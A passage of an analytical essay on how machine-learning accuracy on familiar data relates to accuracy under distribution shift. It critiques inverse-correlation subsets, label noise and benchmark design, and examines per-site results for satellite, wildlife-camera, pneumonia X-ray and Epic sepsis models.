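This matters because the algorithm can enlarge a subset with cases that every model gets right. Such cases make the decline shallower but barely affect the correlation. Suppose that for every 10-point gain in ID accuracy, accuracy falls by 10 points on 5,000 X-rays and stays at 100% on another 50,000. Accuracy on all 55,000 then falls by only 0.9 points, but the correlation is still nearly −1. Reading this as "better models do worse on 77% of patients" would overstate the number of affected patients by a factor of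 eleven.

It is hard to tell from correlations alone how many such cases the real subsets contain. The researchers report that every model scores above chance on the selected Camelyon17 patches, which is consistent with a large share of easy cases. On Terra Incognita, some models score near or below chance.

The slope identity, by which the pooled slope is a weighted mean of the parts' slopes, limits how steep the X-ray decline can be. The subset holds 55,000 images and the remainder 16,433, so pooled accuracy can rise only if

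$$b_{\text{remainder}}>\frac{55{,}000}{16{,}433}\,|b_{\text{subset}}|\approx 3.3\,|b_{\text{subset}}| .$$

For pooled accuracy to rise, accuracy on the remaining 23% must rise more than three times as steeply as it falls on the subset, and it cannot exceed 100%. If one model's pooled accuracy is 10 points higher than another's, and its accuracy on the remainder is 100% rather than 50%, the remainder adds 11.5 points to the pool, so accuracy on the subset can be only 2 points lower. In the extreme case, where accuracy on the remainder goes from 0% to 100%, the subset could lose 17 points. A large inverse subset is therefore hard to combine with a steep overall gain unless the decline on the subset is shallow.

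The university's press summary, Jarvis's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, makes a stronger claim. It quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the model that does best on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the paper's figures for PACS and the X-rays, which are the sizes of the largest subsets that just pass the threshold. At a correlation of −0.30, ID accuracy explains only 9% of the variation between models, so the best ID model need not be anywhere near the bottom. The claim is more plausible for the 42% of X-rays with a correlation of −0.99, where the ranking is almost exactly reversed. Even there, a model that comes last on average across 30,000 images doesn't necessarily fail on each of them, and the gap between first and last could be small.

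Calling the positive trend an artefact of aggregation also slightly overstates the case. In one version of the abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the correlation "is often an artifact", but in the conference proceedings they write that it "can be". The more cautious wording is better supported, because the pooled line correctly predicts how many cases a model will get right on that particular mix, though not which ones.

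### Could wrong labels explain it?

Mislabelled test cases would produce an inverse line even without a spurious correlation. In a task with two classes, a model that gives the true answer with probability $t$ matches a wrong label with probability $1-t$. As models improve and $t$ rises, their measured accuracy on mislabelled cases falls by the same amount.

A modest rate of labeling errors could produce a large inverse subset, since the subset can also include images that every model classifies correctly. If 5% of the 71,433 X-rays had wrong labels, that would be about 3,600 images. Adding 51,400 that all models classify correctly would give an inverse subset of 55,000.

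Salaudeen and colleagues check this using the most-misclassified cases, because random label errors should end up among them. But that group also contains very hard cases with correct labels, on which better models may do slightly better. The effects of the two kinds of case can cancel out and give a correlation near zero, and OODSelect could still select only the mislabelled ones. Asking experts to relabel a sample of the selected images would test this more directly.

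The researchers' analysis of patient characteristics provides fairly weak evidence of real differences between patients. They compared the selected X-rays with the full set and found significant differences in sex, race, the presence of support devices such as tubes, and "Pleural Other", which covers less common abnormalities of the lining around the lungs. The paper reports the prevalence of "Pleural Other" as 61% in the full set and 68% in the subset. These can't be shares of all images, because 39% of the subset is labelled "No Finding", and 68% and 39% add up to more than 100%. They may be shares of only the images for which that label was recorded.

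The paper states that better models performed worse on patients with pleural conditions and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest). Even with the right denominator, a difference in prevalence wouldn't establish this, because a group can be overrepresented in an inverse subset while accuracy for the whole group still rises. One could test the statement by plotting accuracy for all patients with these conditions against ID accuracy, as studies of hidden stratification do for subclasses within a disease label.

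The subsets chosen at different sizes overlap more than random ones would, which the researchers take as evidence that the subsets are coherent. But the search would also keep selecting the same cases if they were mislabelled. The researchers also asked language and vision models to describe what distinguished the selected pictures. The answers included "frost", "motion blur" and, for a collection of ordinary photographs, "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers concede that this method gave inconsistent results.

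### Why vision-language models kept the positive trend

Vision-language models learn from large collections of images paired with text and can classify pictures "zero-shot", without training on the dataset in question. When Salaudeen and colleagues ran such models on the selected cases, the inverse lines disappeared. The lowest correlations were 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita, 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17.

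They caution against taking this as a sign of robustness. If a model has trained on neither the ID nor the OOD images, both sets are new to it. Since many of these datasets are public, the models may instead have trained on all of the images, in which case neither set is new. Either way, the distinction between ID and OOD doesn't apply to these models as it does to the others.

The result suggests that the inverse pattern depends on the training data as well as the test cases. It is also some evidence that wrong labels don't cause the pattern, because a more accurate vision-language model should also disagree with a wrong label. That argument is strongest for everyday photographs. On X-rays and tissue patches, general-purpose models may be close to guessing, and their scores could correlate just because some models favour one answer more than other models do.

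### Inverse lines without selecting the cases

OODSelect varies the test cases and keeps the population of models fixed. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, instead kept the full Camelyon17 test set and varied the models more widely than earlier studies had.

They started with ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. For each network, they froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer with ten seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, longer training raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, but ID accuracy varied little. To get a wider range, they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among these, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy at first, then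 fell as ID accuracy rose further.

When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models with ten passes of training and put all ten networks on one plot, the declines disappeared. The models formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy.

They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, without the special training method. On two of these, one of bird photographs and one of research papers from different years, the training pass with the best ID accuracy was usually not the one with the best OOD accuracy, so stopping training at the ID peak would usually have meant lower OOD accuracy.

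A simplified version of their linear model explains the rise and fall. Suppose a model predicts a number $y$ from two noisy clues. The first clue has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere. The second is spurious, and its error has variance $\alpha^2$, which is small in ID data and large in OOD data. If the errors are independent and the model puts weight $w$ on the spurious clue and $1-w$ on the other, its expected squared error is

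$$(1-w)^2\sigma^2+w^2\alpha^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $w=\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\alpha^2)$. With $\sigma^2=1$, an ID value of $\alpha^2=0.25$ and an OOD value of $\alpha^2=4$, the best weight is 0.8 for ID data and 0.2 for OOD data. As $w$ goes from 0 to 0.2, both errors fall. From 0.2 to 0.8, the ID error keeps falling, from 0.65 to 0.20, while the OOD error climbs from 0.80 to 2.60. A study whose models all have weights below 0.2 would find a rising line, and one whose models lie between 0.2 and 0.8 would find an inverse one.

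Wrong labels in the training data can push models into that second range. *Accuracy on the wrong line* tested this on FMoW by adding an artificial link between region and label, setting the label-noise rate at 50%, and training more than 400 models. It reports that the link alone didn't reverse the trend. The paper explains that a model can fit wrong labels exactly only by using irrelevant features. Each of these has little effect on familiar data, but when the data shift, their effects can add up and change the prediction. In the paper's simulations, a larger training set raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because at a fixed rate of label noise it also contained more wrong labels to memorise.

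### Do benchmarks with a clean line test the wrong thing?

If spurious correlations are common and harmful, it is odd that OOD accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy on so many benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks are misspecified because their OOD data don't include the shifts that would make a spurious correlation harmful. If grass goes with cows in both training and test pictures, a model that relies on grass will do well on both, and the test can't distinguish it from a model that recognises cows.

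*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper led by Salaudeen, states that for a test to be useful, the link between the spurious feature and the label must reverse in the OOD data, or at least become much weaker relative to the noise. The paper reports that benchmarks with such a reversal don't have a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. On this view, a strong positive correlation suggests that a benchmark can't measure resistance to spurious correlations, and OODSelect can extract a better test from an existing benchmark.

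The argument is convincing for people who develop methods against spurious correlations, since they need test data on which those correlations do harm. It is less convincing as a criticism of the line relating ID and OOD accuracy. Someone deploying a wildlife classifier wants to know how well it will do at the cameras where it will be used. If backgrounds there are mostly as helpful as in training, a rising line accurately describes performance across those cameras. And if we accepted only benchmarks without a line as valid, no result could count as evidence that OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy.

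Salaudeen and colleagues anticipate part of this objection in the OODSelect paper, namely that a correlation which holds in aggregate isn't spurious. They reply that biases such as the association between occupation and gender are widespread, so they can appear in both training and test data and still harm the people who don't fit them. That is a good reason to report results for those people separately, even if the overall trend is right.

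They recommend running OODSelect on every new OOD benchmark and treating large inverse subsets as evaluation targets. But a subset chosen this way depends on the models used to choose it, so a new type of model may score well on it just because it makes different mistakes, as the vision-language results suggest. The procedure also takes a lot of computing time. The X-ray experiments took 286 GPU-hours, and the Camelyon17 experiments took 350. It also needs correct answers for all the OOD cases, which a hospital considering a new model seldom has.

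Work by other groups supports the narrower point that OOD benchmarks vary in what they detect. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that OOD test sets for question answering differed greatly in how well they measured models' robustness to known shortcuts. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined provenance shift, in which the link between a label and the source of the data changes. It found no strong correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on the worst-performing group, but with only five training runs, it could easily have missed a moderate one. The similarity of the link between source and label in the training and test data was a better guide to OOD performance.

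## What do wildlife-camera and satellite results show camera by camera and region by region?

OODSelect's subsets don't correspond to sites, so we need separate results for real cameras and regions to see whether accuracy falls there. On the satellite benchmark FMoW, accuracy in the worst region rises with in-distribution accuracy but stays far below the average. There is less evidence for individual wildlife cameras because the standard score combines their results.

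### The worst satellite region follows its own line

Koh and colleagues usually aim for a low average error when every test site is new, as with wildlife cameras. When the training data already covers all the sites, as with the five FMoW regions, they aim for a low error at the worst site.

On FMoW, Miller and colleagues found that average and worst-region accuracy both have a nearly linear relationship with accuracy on familiar images, with an R² above 0.98 for each. Models that do better on familiar images therefore also do better in the worst region, but accuracy there is much lower.

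The baseline of Koh and colleagues scored 53.0% overall and 32.3% in Africa, which gives a rough idea of how much lower the line for Africa is. If both lines pass through the baseline's results and have a slope of 1 on the probit scale, a model would need about 57% ID accuracy to get half of all the later images right, but about 76% to get half of those from Africa right.

The worst-region line still fit fairly well when Miller and colleagues varied the settings, training time and training set size of three kinds of model. Its R² stayed above 0.91, compared with 0.99 for average accuracy. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better in the worst region, but only by about as much as their higher ID accuracy predicted. The same was true of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images, when the researchers retrained only its last layer on FMoW.

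A shortage of training images doesn't explain the gap by itself. Africa has the second-fewest training images, but Oceania has the fewest, and the baseline was most accurate there. The baseline also did well on African images from before 2013.

Reporting the worst region separately therefore reveals a gap but not a reversal. A reversal is still possible in the other four regions, because Miller and colleagues plotted only the average and the worst region, not a separate line for each. For example, if the lowest regional accuracy rises from 30% to 35% with the better model, every region must now be at 35% or above, but one of them could have dropped from 60% to 50%.

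### Do newer methods help the worst region?

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, LADDER, that raises overall accuracy on FMoW but does little for the worst region. LADDER trains a separate classifier for each source of training data. When images arrive from a new source, it compares their general look with that of each training source and gives more weight to the classifiers trained on similar sources. It needs a batch of images from the new source, but no labels for them.

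The table compares LADDER with ordinary training and with ARM-CML, an earlier method that also adjusts its predictions using unlabelled images from the new source. Each method's ID figure is its OOD accuracy plus the drop that Jiang and colleagues report.

| FMoW | ID accuracy | Overall OOD accuracy | Mean of the regions | Worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.8% | 46.7% | 45.5% | 30.7% |
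| ARM-CML | 56.5% | 47.9% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
| LADDER | 59.1% | 50.2% | 49.1% | 31.5% |
| Baseline of Koh and colleagues | 59.7% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 32.3% |

LADDER improves on ordinary training by 3.5 points in overall accuracy but by only 0.8 points in worst-region accuracy. With ordinary training, worst-region accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over five runs, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance. One likely reason for the small gain is that Jiang and colleagues treated years, not regions, as the sources. They also used a single set of weights for the whole test set, so LADDER did not adjust for Africa in particular.

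Their full comparison covers ten methods, including variants of LADDER. Each extra point of ID accuracy is associated with about 1.1 points of overall OOD accuracy but only 0.7 points in the worst region. This agrees with the rising line from 2021, but the worst region falls further behind the average as models improve. The evidence is weak because the ID accuracies span less than four points and four of the ten methods share the same trained network.

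None of the ten matched the older baseline on either OOD measure. The training set-ups differ, so the newer figures are better for comparing methods with one another than for judging progress since 2020. All ten use ResNet-50, which is small by current standards, and the gap could differ for much larger models.

### Two ways to define familiar photographs

On iWildCam, the strength of the trend depends on how researchers choose the ID test pictures. The first version of the benchmark randomly split pictures from the training cameras between training and testing. But wildlife cameras shoot in bursts, so pictures of the same animal, taken seconds apart, were often in both sets. A model could score well on the test pictures by memorising training pictures from the same burst. The current version avoids most of this overlap by splitting the pictures by date.

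With the random split, Miller and colleagues found a much weaker link between scores at familiar and new cameras. The pretrained networks all scored similarly high at familiar cameras, but their scores at new cameras varied widely. The clearer trends described earlier appeared only with the date split. The two experiments also differed in image size, training settings and the filtering of doubtful labels, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause of the difference in results.

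The date split doesn't remove every near-duplicate, because empty frames from the same camera at the same time of day can look almost identical on different dates. The problem is worse for anyone who tests a model on random frames from their own camera, because the model may have trained on the same animal in the same pose.

Even with the date split, models with the same ID score can perform differently at new cameras. Pretrained networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tended to do better at new cameras than other pretrained networks with the same ID score, but the networks with the best scores overall used no weight decay.

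### Accuracy at individual cameras

Macro F1 on iWildCam pools all 48 test cameras, so it doesn't show how well a model does at any one of them. Calculating it for each camera would let a few photos of a rare species affect the score too much. If a camera photographs 98 deer and 2 hares and a model calls them all deer, accuracy is 98%, but macro F1 is only about 49% because the two hares count as much as all the deer.

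According to *SATOYAMACT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026), a study of wildlife cameras in Japan, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that accuracy drops substantially at camera locations that are not in the training data. The photographs from the 2018 study became the Terra Incognita benchmark, in which OODSelect found an inverse subset at one location.

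*WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports a larger drop. A version of CLIP adapted to African wildlife photographs scored 84.77% on such photographs but only 16.17% on American ones. Both the species and the cameras differ between the continents, though, and a single figure for America doesn't show whether some cameras did much worse than others.

Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on iWildCam, this time treating each camera location as a source. They come closer to camera-by-camera results by reporting site-averaged accuracy as well as pooled accuracy. They trained on only 64 locations instead of the usual 243, so the scores are well below the benchmark's own baseline.

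| iWildCam | Pooled accuracy | Site-averaged accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.3% | 33.3% | 11.2 |
| ARM-CML | 54.1% | 49.5% | 14.7 |
| LADDER | 61.7% | 50.0% | 11.6 |

The site average covers only the 35 locations with at least 50 pictures, because accuracy measured on a few pictures is very noisy. Jiang and colleagues left worst-location accuracy out of the comparison because it was "nearly degenerate" with or without the 50-picture filter. Presumably at least one camera scores close to zero under every method, so worst-location accuracy would barely differ between methods.

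LADDER's pooled accuracy is 7.6 points above ARM-CML's, but its site-averaged accuracy is only 0.5 points higher. If Jiang and colleagues used the benchmark's standard test pictures, these figures imply that LADDER did worse than ARM-CML at some cameras.

With LADDER, accuracy must have fallen at one or more of the 35 cameras and risen by more elsewhere. If it had fallen at none of them, the average gain of 0.5 points would mean that the gains at all 35 added up to only about 17 points. No camera in the dataset took more than 8,494 pictures, which is a fifth of the standard test set, so even if a camera of that size had gained all 17 points, pooled accuracy would have risen by only 3.4 points. The 13 cameras below the 50-picture limit could add at most 1.5 more, which would leave 2.7 points of the pooled gain unexplained.

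This calculation compares two methods, so it doesn't show that accuracy at those cameras falls steadily as ID accuracy rises. Plotting ID accuracy against accuracy at each camera, over many models, would test that directly, but Miller and colleagues fitted their lines only to the pooled score. These results therefore give only indirect evidence that cameras on iWildCam diverge sharply as models improve.

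### A difficult region in Japan

Inoshita and colleagues report results by region and camera position for 12,642 pictures of animals, cropped from photographs and video frames, from three regions of Japan where farmland and woodland mix. They trained four kinds of model on two regions and tested them on the third, repeating this until each region had been the test region. All four were least accurate in Wakayama, where accuracy ranged from 59.3% to 80.3%, compared with 83.9% to 97.5% in Mie and 81.6% to 95.7% in Shizuoka.

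The Mie pictures are photographs and the others are video frames, so part of the difference could come from the type of camera. But the gap remained when Inoshita and colleagues used only video, with 53.1% in Wakayama and 83.6% in Shizuoka.

The four models rank in the same order in Wakayama as in Mie. As with Africa on FMoW, accuracy in the hardest region improves with better models but stays lower than elsewhere. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that better pretrained models can't overcome the difficulty because it lies in the data. That seems too strong, since the error rate in Wakayama fell from 40.7% with the weakest model to 19.7% with the strongest. But the average error rate in the other two regions fell proportionally more, from 17.3% to 3.5%. The weakest model was 2.4 times as likely to misclassify a picture from Wakayama as one from the other regions, and the strongest was 5.6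 times as likely.

They also tried GroupDRO, a training method that gives extra weight to whichever group the model is doing worst on. When they trained only the last layer, the gap in macro F1 between Wakayama and the other regions shrank from 14.3 points to 8.5. It shrank almost entirely because Mie's score fell from 53.6 to 43.0, while Wakayama's barely moved, from 37.1 to 37.5. When they trained the whole network, GroupDRO was slightly less accurate in Wakayama than ordinary training (71.0% against 72.4%).

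Inoshita and colleagues held out one camera position at a time within Wakayama. The table compares a simple classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network with a different network they trained in full.

| Camera position in Wakayama | Simple classifier | Fully trained network | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadleaf forest, upper | 66.1% | 86.6% | 20.5 |
| Broadleaf forest, middle | 63.3% | 92.7% | 29.4 |
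| Broadleaf forest, lower | 61.4% | 86.0% | 24.6 |
| Conifer forest | 57.5% | 78.4% | 20.9 |
| Field | 47.2% | 90.7% | 43.5 |
| Pond | 73.2% | 95.6% | 22.4 |
| Another position, with only 75 pictures | 76.0% | 97.5% | 21.5 |

The fully trained network was more accurate than the simple classifier at every position, but its gain at the field was more than twice its gain at some of the others. The field was the simple classifier's worst position and the network's fourth best. A list of weak cameras made for one model may therefore be wrong for the next. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and most of the network's figures come from a single run.

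Inoshita and colleagues show examples from Wakayama of hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs that the simple classifier labelled as sika deer with 97% to 99% confidence, but they don't report how often this happened. Sika deer make up 45% of the whole dataset, so a model that labels too many animals as deer can still be fairly accurate at many cameras while being useless to a farmer who wants a warning about wild boar.

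High confidence was also a less reliable sign of a correct label in Wakayama. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of the simple classifier's predictions, accuracy there rose from 59.3% to 81.5%. In the other two regions, the more confident half was almost 99% correct. Sending the less confident half to an expert would help most in Wakayama, but nearly a fifth of the classifier's remaining labels there would still be wrong.

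An overall figure hid a similar weakness in detecting species that were absent from the training data. The researchers measured this by AUROC, the probability that a picture of a new species gets a higher novelty score than a picture of a known one; guessing would give 0.5. The simple classifier scored 0.825 overall but only 0.663 in Wakayama, compared with 0.844 in Shizuoka and 0.964 in Mie.

### Why accuracy differs between cameras

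One cause is the spurious link between a camera's background and the species it usually photographs. Santamaria and colleagues attribute part of the drop between Africa and America to background, lighting and other surroundings. To reduce the effect, they combine each picture with a generated description of the animal's appearance, which should depend less on the place. They report that this raised accuracy by 30% for models such as BioCLIP, which is specialised for plants and animals. The gain fits their explanation but doesn't separate the effect of background from that of other differences between the continents.

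The camera's angle may also matter. Miller and colleagues conjecture that networks learn from ImageNet's varied photographs to recognise objects from many viewpoints. This could explain why pretrained networks follow a separate line on iWildCam but not on FMoW, where every picture is taken from overhead. They didn't test this explanation.

Many animals are active at night, when cameras switch to infrared and record in black and white. About three quarters of the Japanese pictures are infrared. Inoshita and colleagues isolated the effect of switching between colour and infrared by using only sika deer. A model trained on daytime colour pictures recognised 63% of the deer in infrared, and one trained on infrared recognised 75% of those in daytime colour. A model trained mostly on daytime pictures could therefore do well at a camera on a busy daytime trail and badly at a nearby one that records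 mainly at night.

Accuracy can differ between cameras even if the model recognises each species equally well everywhere, because the mix of species differs. Suppose a model identifies 95% of deer and 40% of hares. Its accuracy is 89.5% at a camera where 90% of the animals are deer and the rest are hares, but 56.5% at one where 30% are deer and the rest are hares. Suppose a newer model identifies 98% of deer but only 35% of hares. Accuracy rises to 91.7% at the first camera and falls to 53.9% at the second. If a large majority of pictures come from cameras like the first, overall accuracy rises.

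In the Japanese data, raccoon dogs dominate in Mie, deer and wild boar in Wakayama, and deer and macaques in Shizuoka. If Wakayama is left out, the training set may therefore contain few wild boar, which would help explain why the model misclassifies some of Wakayama's boar as deer.

iWildCam wrongly labels some empty frames with an animal's name. At a camera with many of these frames, measured accuracy could fall as models get better at identifying empty frames.

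Label quality can also vary between cameras. Inoshita and colleagues had two experts independently label the same 1,000 pictures. The experts agreed on 77.7% of them, and on 94.8% of those that both assigned to a species. Most disagreements were about whether an animal was identifiable or present at all. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.687 overall but only 0.396 at the Wakayama field, where the simple classifier also performed worst. But doubtful labels probably don't explain most of the simple classifier's errors there, because the fully trained network matched the labels on 90.7% of the field pictures of known species.

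## How much does a medical model's accuracy vary from hospital to hospital?

A medical model can work well at one hospital and do little better than guessing at another. Models that recognised tumours equally well in tissue from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at a new hospital. A widely used sepsis model varied less across nine hospitals in one network, but at two of them it ranked patients barely better than chance. Some of this variation comes from differences in hospitals' patients and in how they label cases, rather than from how well the models recognise disease.

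### Camelyon17, where the line breaks down

On Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph-node tissue, in-distribution accuracy poorly predicts accuracy at the hospital not seen in training. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at that hospital, where 50% is chance.

Miller and colleagues averaged the results over ten training runs in case random differences between runs had obscured an underlying line, but the line still didn't appear. However, averaging ten independent runs only reduces random variation to about a third, and Teney and colleagues showed with ten networks how much OOD accuracy on this dataset can vary with the random seed alone.

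The result also depends on which hospital is unseen. Salaudeen and colleagues found a nearly perfect line at hospital 4 and a looser one at hospital 5, so a clean line at one hospital doesn't guarantee one at another.

An accuracy of 50% at a new hospital can have different causes. The model may be unable to distinguish tumour from normal tissue there. Or it may still give tumour patches higher scores than normal ones, but a difference in staining pushes nearly all the scores to the same side of the cut-off. In that case, moving the cut-off would solve most of the problem.

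### Ranking patients and setting an alarm

Most medical models give each patient a score, and the hospital chooses a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who trigger the alarm. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who don't trigger it. Changing the threshold changes both.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) measures how well the scores rank patients, whatever the threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random patient with the disease has a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half:

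$$\text{AUROC}=P(S_{\text{ill}}>S_{\text{healthy}})+\tfrac12\,P(S_{\text{ill}}=S_{\text{healthy}}).$$

Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose every patient's score is 20 points lower at a new hospital because its laboratory uses different equipment. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. But an alarm set at 40 now goes off only for patients who would have scored at least 60 elsewhere, so it misses sick patients who would have scored between 40 and 60. The hospital can fix this by lowering the threshold to 20. If the model ranks patients less accurately at the new hospital, changing the threshold only trades missed patients for false alarms, and the hospital has to retrain the model or use a different one.

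Alarms can also become less useful even when there is no problem with the ranking or the threshold. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at two hospitals, one where 20% of patients have the disease and one where 2% do. The results for every 1,000 patients are as follows.

| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
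| Missed patients | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 89.8% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 14% |
| Accuracy of a model that never raises an alarm | 80% | 98% |

Accuracy rises slightly because this model is better at recognising healthy patients than ill ones, and the second hospital has more healthy patients. Meanwhile, the share of alarms that are correct, or positive predictive value, falls from two in three to about one in seven. If $p$ is the prevalence, this share is

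$$\frac{p\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{p\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}.$$

A nurse at the second hospital would soon learn to ignore the alarm, even though the model's accuracy is higher there.

### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested each network on X-rays of other patients from these two hospitals and on X-rays from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The three sources supplied 158,323 X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

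| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at only one hospital did worse at the other. The network trained on data from both did about as well at each hospital as the network trained there alone, although its pooled AUROC of 0.931 makes it seem far better.

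Pooled accuracy at a fixed threshold can't exceed the accuracy at the best site, but pooled AUROC can exceed every site's AUROC because it also compares patients from different hospitals. Given the numbers of patients, only about a quarter of the comparisons here involve two patients from the same hospital. Nearly three quarters compare a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it, and the network can get those right just by recognising the hospital. To reach a pooled AUROC of 0.931, it must have got at least 97% of them right. Giving every Mount Sinai patient the same high score and every NIH patient the same low one achieves an AUROC of 0.861.

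A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right. But most regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token wouldn't have stopped a network from recognising the hospital.

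Zech and colleagues describe the fall in AUROC from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana as a failure to generalise. Much of the fall occurs because the 0.931 is inflated, since the same network scored slightly below 0.815 at each of the two hospitals it was trained on. The Indiana figure is uncertain, though, because it is based on only 39 cases of pneumonia (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885).

Another experiment gives better evidence that the hospital cue does harm. The researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

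| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better a network does on the pooled data, the worse it does in Indiana. The researchers created this small inverse relationship, so we know its cause. The Indiana figures rest on the same 39 cases and are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, so we can't be sure how steep the decline is.

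Pooling also distorts the choice of threshold. Zech and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set, chosen to give 95% sensitivity. For the network trained on both hospitals, specificity was 70.6% on the pooled test set, but only 45.1% at Mount Sinai and 23.4% at the NIH. The pooled threshold must have had a specificity above 60% at the NIH, because otherwise the pooled specificity would have been below 70.6% even with no false alarms at Mount Sinai. It was therefore much stricter than the NIH's own threshold, and must have caught fewer than 95% of the NIH's pneumonia cases even though it caught 95% of those in the pool.

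### One sepsis model at many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alarm threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and about one flag in eight was correct. Its overall accuracy at that threshold was about 80%, while a model that never raised an alarm would have been 93% accurate.

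Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also make the model miss more sepsis cases, and it was already missing 67% of them. The main problem was that the model ranked patients poorly by risk, with an AUROC of 0.63.

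The Michigan result came from one health system. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons and colleagues for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026).

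| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The unweighted mean of the nine AUROCs is 0.65. This overstates the model's performance, because hospitals A and B had about 59% of all the sepsis cases and the model was close to guessing at both. Counting every hospital equally usually makes failures at a neglected site easier to see, but here it gives too little weight to the two worst sites.

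According to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary by the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. In the table, the correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.80, but it is only about −0.2 without hospitals A and B. With only nine hospitals, we can't learn much about which of these characteristics matters.

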